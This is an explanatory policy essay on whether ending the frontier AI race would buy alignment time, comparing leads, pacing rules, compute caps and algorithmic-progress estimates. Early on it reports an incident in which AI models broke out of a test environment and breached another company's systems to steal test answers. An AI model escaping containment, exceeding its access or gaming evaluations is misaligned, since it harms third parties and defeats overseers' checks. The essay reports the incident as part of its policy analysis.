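# Whether ending the frontier AI race would buy useful time for alignment research

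## What ending the race would mean and how to count the time it buys

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend, including when nobody is checking. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. A small number of companies build them, the leading ones in the United States and their closest followers in China. Each new generation needs a great deal of compute (specialised chips and the time and electricity to run them), which Anthropic, one of the leading companies, calls the most important ingredient. Many researchers, including some who run these companies, fear that developers will build systems too capable to control before anyone has learned to align them. Several proposals would therefore replace the competition with a single international project, or hold all developers to a common pace, so that alignment researchers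 have longer to work. People who agree about the danger disagree widely about how much time this would add and, separately, how much good the extra time would do.

Frontier development is a race in the sense that several companies or states take part and each expects to lose something important if another gets ahead. A company that falls behind loses customers and the revenue that pays for researchers and chips. Governments fear for their military position. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that a Chinese lead would let China "militarily dominate democracies". Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes this warning and objects that a better model does not by itself source minerals, build factories or move drones to a battlefield. He may be right, but governments that fear falling behind have a reason to race either way. A developer can want everybody to slow down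 and still refuse to go first, because a company that slows alone falls behind less cautious rivals, as experts told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

Two events in 2026 brought this problem to the attention of non-specialists. AI systems began to do much of the work of designing and training their successors, which is called recursive self-improvement. Then, in July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment. Nolan reports that they then breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives these events as his two reasons for deciding that the industry must slow down.

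### Three ways to end or soften the race

The most thorough remedy is to give frontier AI development to a single internationally governed organisation and to ban or cap it elsewhere. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note by the philosopher William MacAskill, sets out an unusually concrete version, including a draft treaty. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can.) MacAskill models the project on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and countries essential to the chip industry, such as the Netherlands and Japan. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, but major decisions would need two thirds. Members would ban frontier training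 runs outside the project. Non-members that stopped their own frontier training would receive cheap access to the project's AI and a share of the equity, while those that continued would lose all AI-related trade.

So the ban would bind only the members, though other countries would have an incentive to join. China could join but would not be a founder. MacAskill wants the project to start by funding training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and he accepts that this would bring AGI sooner. The larger runs would put the project far enough ahead to pause and resume at will during the intelligence explosion, the period in which AI systems improve AI systems ever faster. He thinks the ability to pause then, even for a few months at a time, could be "hugely valuable".

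An international slowdown would leave many developers in place and put all of them under limits that governments agree on and verify. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, favours this route. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) says the group wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a deal. Such a deal would not require companies to merge, but each side would have to trust that the other is not training models in secret. For this reason, the think tank IFP recommends that Washington use its talks with Beijing to prepare verification measures now.

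The mildest option is a set of national pacing rules, which would slow frontier development without stopping it. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) gives the example of capping the compute that companies spend on research while letting them keep selling their existing models. Amodei prefers a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days in which a developer may not use a markedly stronger model to improve its successors. He also wants outside evaluators inside every frontier company, with roughly the access of an employee, because nobody can otherwise tell whether a company is keeping to the pace. His plan ends in global coordination, but a single country could adopt most of it alone. The tradeoff is a smaller effect. Lifland's group estimates that such a waiting period would cause a delay of months.

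### Leads, letters and summits in late 2026

A country that slows down alone can slow only by the length of its lead, meaning the time a developer could stand still before its nearest rival caught up. Amodei accepts this limit for the democracies as a group. In Bauschard's account of the first essay, they can slow only by the amount of their lead over projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party.

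Parrack puts that lead at a few months of research. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published in November 2026, puts American companies six to nine months ahead. Suppose the true figure is eight months and both sides would otherwise advance at the same speed. American developers could then halt for eight months or run at half speed for sixteen. Either choice would delay them by eight months in total and let China draw level.

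Parrack disputes the assumption of equal speed. The United States has about nine times China's AI compute by Parrack's count, and about seven times by Wang's. One leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. Research speeds up less than proportionally as machines and AI workers are added, so Parrack estimates that this 3.5-fold advantage makes the American company's research about 1.9 times as fast. If the estimate holds, the company could run at a little over half speed without losing ground, and the delay would keep growing as long as the advantage lasted. This is a far more generous allowance than Amodei's. But it holds only while Chinese developers have to do their own research, and Parrack concedes that theft or copying could suddenly eliminate much or all of the American lead.

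Leads between the American companies are harder to measure, and single decisions can change them. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026, according to Parrack. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. In November, the company also postponed its next large training run by six weeks.

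Staff at these companies had already asked for help with the problem in *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement they published on 28 July 2026. Eventually 1,386 people signed it, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories wrote that the world lacks the means to slow frontier development deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build those means. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause.

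*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an early count in which signers made up 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google, including DeepMind, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. A much larger share of the companies' leaders signed, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that when Amodei published his first essay in September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him within a day.

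Governments have not gone as far. American and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). At a summit days later, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

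The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on what BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) calls "minimum guardrails". Just before the meeting, the United States tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China. The most specific commitment on record comes from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said that both leaders want humans involved in every military decision made with AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A promise about weapons and a channel for incidents may build trust, but neither slows the training of AI models.

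### From calendar delay to useful time

Advocates of slowing down tend to quote a number of years. Alignment researchers would not receive all of them. Calendar delay is how much later a given dangerous capability arrives than it would have under the race. Useful time is the part of that delay which turns into alignment progress that nobody would otherwise have made in time. The two are related roughly as follows:

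useful time = (calendar delay − time outsiders use up − time spent at the wrong stage) × conversion rate

The calendar delay is first estimated as if nobody outside the arrangement made progress, then reduced because outsiders will make some. Some chips will remain beyond the arrangement's control, in non-member countries, in hidden facilities or in clusters too small for the rules to cover, and better methods steadily reduce the number of chips needed for a given capability. If outsiders reach the dangerous capability two years before the project had planned to, the delay is two years shorter.

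Some of the remaining time may come when researchers can do little with it. Amodei says he saw little sense in the calls for a pause in 2023, because the models of that time could not deceive or scheme in any serious way. Studying them to learn about alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are an "almost endless gold mine". If he is right, a year of delay now would help alignment research much more than a year of delay in 2023 would have.

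The conversion rate measures how much of the remaining time yields progress that nobody could have had in time without the delay. At a rate of 1, every month would yield such progress. The rate falls if researchers lack ideas, money or access to the strongest models. It also falls if the work is so easy to divide that a larger staff could have finished it in time without the delay.

An invented example shows how far apart the results can lie. Both columns begin with the same five years.

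| | Favourable case | Unfavourable case |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar delay | 5 years | 5 years |
| Time outsiders use up | 3 months | 3 years |
| Time spent at the wrong stage | 3 months | 18 months |
| Time left | 4.5 years | 6 months |
| Conversion rate | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Useful time | about 4 years | about 5 weeks |

In the unfavourable case, better research alone, with a conversion rate of 0.9, still yields only about five months. Holding the outsiders to three months, and changing nothing else, yields about eight. Doing both yields almost three years, because the conversion rate multiplies the time left after the earlier steps. If outsiders arrive after two years, a planned ten-year delay yields no more time than a five-year one.

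Anyone counting the delay also has to specify which capability is delayed. MacAskill's project might bring AGI forward and still hold back superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The delay would then be negative if measured to AGI but could be long if measured to superintelligence, with most of it falling in the period he cares about.

### The main positions

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, is at one end of the range of views. Mowshowitz reprints comments from MIRI's Nate Soares on the July statement. Soares agrees that society needs to buy time, but for self-improving superintelligence he favors "just not going there". He considers human security measures futile once recursive self-improvement starts in earnest, so on his view years inside a project that keeps building would be of very little use.

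The AI Futures Project believes that many years of slowdown could make the risk very small, but that the American lead is "nowhere near that long", so it insists on a deal with China. If talks failed and China seemed set on racing, Lifland would want the United States to resume as slowly as it could without losing.

Amodei calls stopping or pausing "infeasible and undesirable". He believes even an extra year or two, well used, would greatly reduce the danger. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz adds that Amodei has to believe competent engineering and moderate caution will be enough, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy.

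MacAskill tentatively ranks an international project above the other feasible options, mainly because a monopoly could slow down at the critical moments. But he worries about bureaucracy, bad decisions and the concentration of power, and he is not confident that the project would be better than well-regulated private companies.

Opponents of any slowdown give different reasons. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objects on geopolitical grounds. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, had dissented two days before Amodei's first essay appeared. The pseudonymous wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, doubts that a pause would ever end, arguing that progress depends on a flow of investment that would be hard to restart. Wolajacy also argues that never building superintelligence would be worse than running a moderate risk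 of extinction.

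## How much delay a single project or a slower pace might produce

The published estimates of calendar delay cover pacing measures, such as waiting periods and compute caps, and one scenario in which the United States and China agree to go slowly. They range from a few days to about ten years. Anyone who wants a figure for a single project has to infer it from these estimates. The inference is awkward because a single project would combine chips and researchers that rivals now hold separately, which could make it faster than any of them.

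### What sets the speed of AI progress

Developers can make a model more capable by training it with more compute, or by finding methods that get more out of the same compute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats overall capability as the product of the two:

effective compute = training compute × compute multiplier

The compute multiplier stands for everything researchers have learned about methods. If a new method does with one chip what used to take two, the multiplier doubles.

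Finding such methods takes labour and research compute. Researchers think of ideas and write the code, and experiments show which ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this by Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

In this model, doubling research compute alone speeds up software progress by about 37%, and doubling both compute and labour doubles the speed. Labour now includes AI systems as well as people, so developers use compute to train models, run experiments and run AI workers.

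Different pacing measures restrict different inputs to AI development. A ban on large training runs limits training compute. A cap on research compute limits experiments and the number of AI workers. A waiting period lowers the quality of the AI workers, because researchers have to use older models. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, point out that a proposal can slow development only by reducing one of these inputs or by making developers use them less efficiently, for example by ruling out AI systems that reason in a form people cannot read.

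Replacing several rivals with one organisation removes a reason to hurry, which may matter a great deal, but it leaves the chips and the researchers in place. The delay comes from what the organisation then decides to do with them.

### Estimates for waiting periods, pauses and caps

The AI Futures Project has estimated the delay from several measures. Lifland gives the figures for the training pause and the waiting periods, and Larsen and Dean give the figure for the cap.

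| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run postponed by six weeks while other research continues | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day waiting period throughout the takeoff | Superhuman AI Researcher | about 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period throughout the takeoff | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 day waiting period from January 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher | about 2 months |
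| 60 to 90 day waiting period from January 2027 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | about 1 year |

A Superhuman AI Researcher matches the best people at AI research, so it can fully automate that work. Top-Expert-Dominating AI comes later and can automate nearly all white-collar work. The takeoff is the period of rapid progress through these milestones towards superintelligence.

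The group's model is a feedback loop. AI systems supply part of the research labour, which combines with research compute to produce better methods. Better methods and more training compute produce stronger AI systems, which supply more and better labour. A measure weakens one part of the loop, and the delay is how much later a milestone arrives with the measure than without it.

This explains why postponing a training run adds so little delay. Suppose Anthropic postpones its next pretraining run, the first and largest stage of training a model, by six weeks. Its researchers keep experimenting in the meantime, with help from existing models, so the run can use six weeks' worth of better methods when it starts. In the forecasting model, later milestones are delayed by only 5 to 7% of the length of the pause, although Lifland thinks this slightly understates the effect. Stopping all research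 for six weeks would delay those milestones by slightly less than six weeks, because chip makers would keep delivering chips.

A waiting period causes more delay because it applies to every new generation of models. Lifland estimates that it would delay the first milestone by roughly its own length and the second by nearly twice that, probably because new generations follow each other faster once AI does most of the research, so developers have to wait more often. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* adds, in favour of such rules, that they slow development most if the takeoff is fast, so people who doubt that AI can improve itself rapidly should expect little delay from them. The 60 to 90 day estimate is generous, though, because Lifland applies the rule to every incremental improvement of a model, whereas Amodei proposed it only for markedly stronger models.

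The year of delay from a 15% cap depends on how much compute companies now use for capabilities research, which outsiders do not know. Larsen and Dean give a hypothetical example of a company's disclosure, in which 64% of compute goes to capabilities research, 19% to customers and 4% to research that does not advance capabilities.

The delay from capping capabilities research depends on the share of compute a company was already using for it. Suppose research speed rises as compute to the power 0.4, an exponent chosen only for illustration. Cutting the share from 64% to 15% would then make research about 1.8 times slower, so work that would have taken 15 months would take about 27, a delay of about a year. If the company had been using only 40%, the same cap would delay the work by about seven months. This rough calculation leaves out the feedback loop, so its agreement with Larsen and Dean's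 figure doesn't confirm that figure. It does show that a cap causes a longer delay when the milestone is further away.

Caps and waiting periods therefore complement each other. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, group members elifland and romeo (2026) judge caps to be about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. They would ideally use both, because a cap slows research immediately, while more of a waiting period's benefits come later.

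Either measure works only if companies comply. Under the proposed cap, a company would log and classify every job run on its chips and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. Dean and Larsen (2026) concede in the full web version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that the basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%.

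Some progress would continue even under full compliance. The AI Futures Project has also considered a rule requiring companies to spend 70% of their compute on customers and 25% on published safety research. That would leave 5% for capabilities, but the group assumes discoveries from the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute. Even if companies had to spend all their compute on customers, they could build up training data for later, and their engineers could find ways to run existing models more cheaply.

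These estimates are highly uncertain. Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. Members of the group also disagree about how close the takeoff is, with median dates for the full automation of software engineering ranging from 2027 to 2030. Larsen and Dean say they published quickly and are not very confident in any detail of their proposal. Because a single group produced all the figures, a mistake in its view of how AI research works would affect every row of the table.

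The race might also be slower than such a model assumes. Parrack argues that a steadier pace could avoid setbacks like OpenAI's in 2026 and might produce progress as fast as a sprint or faster. That is good news for an American official worried about China but bad news for anyone who wants more time, since a rule that only prevents accidents might produce no calendar delay.

Delay is also only one way to get more safety research done before dangerous systems arrive. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. Taking compute from capabilities research delays new capabilities, but taking it from customers does not. If development at full speed would bring a 75% chance of catastrophe, then in Gan's baseline case, moving compute from customers to safety research early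 on reduces that chance to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research did at most one percentage point better.

If that is right, a modest delay adds little once safety researchers have enough compute. But Gan's regulator limits how long any capability may be delayed, so the result is weak evidence about a slowdown of many years.

### A decade by agreement

The AI Futures Project estimates that the US leads China by four to eight months in raw capability, but that Chinese developers would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because they learn so much from American models and methods. It concludes that domestic pacing can produce a delay of at most about a year. A 15% cap might use up most of that year. The group thinks an international agreement could extend the delay to years, possibly decades.

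The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes such an agreement in detail and calls it Plan A. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. If it would otherwise have arrived in 2030, the delay is ten years. The 2030 date is uncertain, since the group expects companies to build AI smarter than humans within the next one to ten years.

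Under Plan A, dozens of companies around the world, rather than a single project, catch up with the frontier and then advance slowly together. They publish all their AI research, so governments can see what is happening and enforce the limits. Companies also have less reason to rush for discoveries that they must immediately share with competitors.

The ten years differ in kind from the figures in the table because Larsen and his co-authors present Plan A mainly as a recommendation and do not expect governments to carry it out. They do predict that the plan would have the consequences they describe. The 2040 date reflects how long they think developers should and could take under a deal that holds. It is not evidence that governments would make or keep the deal.

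If the deal broke down, part of the delay could disappear. Chips would pile up during the slowdown, and developers could then turn them all to capabilities research at once, which is known as the overhang problem. Suppose the race was one year from superintelligence when all development stopped, and the deal collapsed four years later. With many more chips available, the last year of work might take six months, so superintelligence would arrive three and a half years late instead of four. The sudden jump would also be more dangerous than the steady progress it replaced. Plan A therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction", under which neither side could count on keeping its chips if the deal fell apart.

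A single project could in principle produce as long a delay as Plan A. Like Plan A, it would need a ban that binds everyone who could otherwise continue, and a decision to go slowly. The merger might make the ban easier to enforce, since inspectors would have fewer legitimate developers to watch, but someone would still have to decide to go slowly.

### How pooling could make a project faster

Merging the Western developers into one project, with China still outside it, could even make dangerous AI arrive sooner. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, Forethought, 2024) argues that combining the developers' compute would speed the project up. It could also reduce the pressure to race, because a larger lead would let the project pause later, between human-level AI and superintelligence.

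Hadshar and Davidson then list reasons why this might not happen. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could slow the project down. China might respond by pooling its own resources, trying harder to steal the project's models, or blockading Taiwan, which supplies many of the chips. And if governments had justified the merger as a way to beat China, the project's leaders would find it politically harder to pause at the crucial moment, however large their lead. Hadshar and Davidson cannot say whether the project would be faster or slower on balance. They tentatively think centralisation would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power.

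Some of these objections weaken if China joins the project. A project that includes every major power has no rival to beat, so it has less reason to use its extra speed. But it could still use that speed, and a government that came to distrust the arrangement might push for it to do so.

*How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates how large a training run could be if the US government consolidated private AI compute and spent as large a share of national income as it did on the Manhattan Project or Apollo at their peaks. Apollo's share, 0.8% of GDP, would be about $244 billion a year. By extrapolating chip sales, Berg and Ho estimate that the project could use the equivalent of 27 million Nvidia H100 chips. These would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, but they think planned gas plants could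 supply that power.

They conclude that such a project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10^29 arithmetic operations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-4. That would be roughly two years ahead of the existing trend. Consolidation alone, without the extra money, would give the largest project four to five times as much compute. That would put training runs about a year ahead of the trend, as expected if training compute grows fourfold each year.

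The estimate dates from July 2025, and the end of 2027 is now only a year away, so the size of the acceleration is more useful than the date. The estimated acceleration may also be too large. Berg and Ho note that developers cannot simply scale up a training run a thousandfold, because they first have to run a series of smaller tests, which take time whatever the budget. War or rising chip prices could also hold such a project back. The project they imagine is meant to go fast, and an international project set up for safety might receive far less money.

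A single project might still have much more compute than any one company has today. With the illustrative exponent of 0.4, tripling compute multiplies research speed by 3^0.4, or about 1.55. At full speed, a project with three times the leading company's compute would finish in about 15 months what takes that company 24. To gain any time, it would have to run at less than about 64% of full speed.

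| Project's speed, as a share of its maximum | Time for work that takes 24 months under the race | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15 months | 9 months sooner |
| 64% | 24 months | none |
| 50% | 31 months | 7 months later |
| 25% | 62 months | 38 months later |

The true exponent could well be higher. Greenblatt's model uses 0.45 for research compute alone, and Parrack's estimate that 3.5 times the compute makes research 1.9 times as fast corresponds to about 0.5. With these exponents, the project would gain time only if it ran below 61% or 57% of its maximum speed, respectively. As AI systems take over more of the labour, extra chips also provide extra researchers, so the advantage of pooling chips grows.

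So a single project that was merely less rushed than today's companies, and ran at three quarters of its maximum speed, would reach dangerous capabilities sooner than the race would. MacAskill accepts an earlier AGI, but someone who wants to delay it should ask for a treaty to limit the project's own compute or speed, as well as ban all others.

### Months of delay and months of progress

A month of delay would have held back more progress in late 2026 than a year earlier. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had staff working at Anthropic from August to October 2026 to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to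 October 2025.

On the main measurement, an index that combines many benchmarks, the scores of Anthropic's models have been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other analyses of the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, and cautions that most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work.

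Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. According to a notice at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. I would therefore not rely on the exact factor, but even the lower estimates suggest some acceleration.

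If the factor is two, a complete six-week halt in research now prevents about as much progress as a twelve-week halt would have at the earlier rate. But if a rule denies a developer an improvement that used to take a year, the developer can now make up the loss in about six months. A rule that halved Anthropic's present speed would only return it to its pace of 2024 and 2025, which many people already considered too fast.

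The cause of the acceleration affects which measure would work best. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Tadepalli thinks AI's share is below half. He argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments, and that this extra compute accounts for much of the acceleration. If he is right, a cap on research compute would be especially effective. METR's estimate, if correct, would strengthen the case for rules on which models researchers may use.

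Cotra estimates how much AI must be adding to research labour if it has doubled overall progress. Training compute has not sped up to match, so the compute multiplier, which measures the gain from better methods, must be growing perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Better methods depend on both labour and research compute. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to around ten times. Cotra compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about twelve times from the company's internal models.

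She expects the gains to compound, and finds that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Such an extrapolation can easily fail, but if it holds, a compute cap would buy less time, because a cap stretches the time that remains. In the earlier calculation, a 15% cap delayed an intelligence explosion that was 15 months away by a year. The same cap would delay one that was eight months away by about six months.

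## How fast the compute needed for a dangerous system falls

A limit on chips weakens over time even if everyone obeys it, because researchers keep finding methods and data that give the same capability for less compute (algorithmic progress). Suppose training a dangerous system takes 100 times as much compute as the largest cluster too small for the rules to cover can supply. If the requirement falls threefold a year, such a cluster will be big enough in a little over four years, or in two years if it falls tenfold a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho surveys estimates for pretraining that range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

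### Why the measured rates differ

Most estimates come from fitting an equation to data on how much compute existing models took, when they appeared and how well they perform. The equation separates the effect of more compute from the effect of a later date. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to more than 200 results on two standard text collections, from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months). That is a fall of about 2.8-fold a year, or roughly 22,000-fold over the whole period.

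This became the standard figure, but it is now mainly of historical interest. The data end in 2023 and cover only pretraining. The equation also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, now calls Parker Whitfill's critique of this assumption potentially devastating, because true progress might be as much as nine times slower. A later statistical study, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), puts many tests on a single scale and finds rates of progress that are higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them.

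Researchers can test which improvements cause the gains by removing one from a model, retraining it, and measuring how much more compute it needs to predict text equally well. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) did this with a small Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Most single changes cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch to the Transformer from an older design called the LSTM, cut it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap, and combining results from separate experiments overstates the total. Such experiments are too expensive to run on large models, and they miss any improvement that nobody thought to test.

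Estimates are much higher when researchers track how soon newer models match older ones using far less compute. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) takes the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of capability with the least compute up to that point, and fits a line through them for each level. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average. The weights are subjective, and the post's own forecast for the following year is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. In the comments, its author acknowledges that the analysis leaves out proprietary models whose compute is unknown, but expects this to make the estimate too low.

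Catch-up is faster partly because followers can copy published methods and train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. The first developer to reach a capability has no stronger model to train on. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities using 3% of the compute needed to train the original. MIRI's estimate also includes gains from post-training (the later stages that turn a raw text predictor into a useful assistant or reasoner), which the 2024 study did not cover.

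Ho's best guess is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold a year, counting all stages of training, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. He is uneasy about this guess because it implies that DeepSeek-V3's methods were about a million times more efficient than those of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two designs don't look that different.

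Better data explains part of the fall in required compute. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) picked one public model recipe and one public data collection from each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on every combination and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. These gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

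Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, reaches a similar estimate from a single case. A small model called nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. Byrnes attributes a factor of six to cheaper hardware. The remaining factor of 100 also equals a 1.9-fold improvement a year, and he attributes the largest share of it to better data. He did not check the split carefully, and both results concern models that are tiny by current standards.

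| Source | What it measures | Fall per year | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023, fitted across models | 2.8-fold | 4.4 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Same period, extrapolated to large models | 2.1-fold | 6 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Same period, small models | under 1.5-fold | over 11 years |
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and data, 2019–2025, small models | 1.9-fold | 7 years |
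| Epoch AI | Ho's best guess, all training | 10-fold | 2 years |
| MIRI | Cheapest model at each level, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 14 to 20 months |

The lowest rates in the table come from small models, and the highest come from followers with access to better models. An outsider with few chips and no help from the frontier should therefore expect a rate near the bottom of the range. A well-funded follower that can buy access to the best models may achieve a much higher rate.

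### Where the 90% figure comes from

People who favour compute limits often say that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If so, outsiders with few chips could use little of it, which would be reassuring. The figure probably comes from the abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference. That abstract attributes "close to 90%" of the gains by 2023 to scale-dependent innovations. A revised version of the paper puts the share at 88%.

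An innovation is scale-dependent if it saves a larger factor in larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues identify two. One is the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, which they estimate saved a factor of 352 at the compute levels of 2023. The other is a 2022 correction, known as Chinchilla, to the rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more data. It saved a factor of 3.7. Everything else in their reconstruction saved 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. Because savings multiply, the paper compares their logarithms:

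share = log(352 × 3.7) / log(3,360) ≈ 88%

The arithmetic is sound, but the 88% is a share of only those gains that could be reconstructed in the paper. The same two innovations account for about 72% of the 22,000-fold gain in the 2024 study. The factor of 352 also depends on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments used fewer than 10^17 arithmetic operations, while the conclusions concern runs about 100,000 times larger. A small error in the LSTM's slope would change the result a lot, as the paper acknowledges.

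More importantly, the figure describes two changes that are already in use. It covers pretraining up to 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces what works. Today's reasoning models depend on that method. The experiments also did not test better data, which Patel and Han found to be the larger source of gains. Nobody has shown that 90% of the progress since 2023, or of future progress, depends on scale.

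### Whether a compute limit would slow ideas as well

The figure is often used to support two different claims. The first is that small users benefit little from new methods, and the evidence for it is fairly good. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 operations, a decade of better methods may have cut the compute needed by only a factor of 20, less than the factor of 32 that Moore's law would give for hardware. Patel and Han add that much research on model design has made larger runs possible by preventing failures that don't occur in small ones. Data is a partial exception, because they find that small models gain a great deal from carefully chosen data, perhaps more than large models do.

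The second claim is that researchers need large experiments to discover better methods, so a cap on compute would also slow their discovery. Gundlach and colleagues argue that some methods appear only slightly helpful, or even harmful, in small tests, and that developers would miss them without large runs. The Chinchilla correction fits this argument. The old rule was nearly as good in small runs, and Byrnes suggests that the mistake survived until 2022 because it did little harm before then and because finding it took a series of massive training runs.

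The Transformer fits much less well. In the same experiments it was already 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times at 3 × 10^16, which one modern AI chip can perform in about a minute. A researcher with one chip could have seen that it was better and that its advantage grew with compute. Only about 16 of the 88 percentage points come from Chinchilla, the innovation that was hard to spot on a small scale. On this evidence, most of the historical gain could have been discovered without large compute, although exploiting it required large compute. However, the evidence covers only published methods, and the companies may have found others at large scale and kept them secret.

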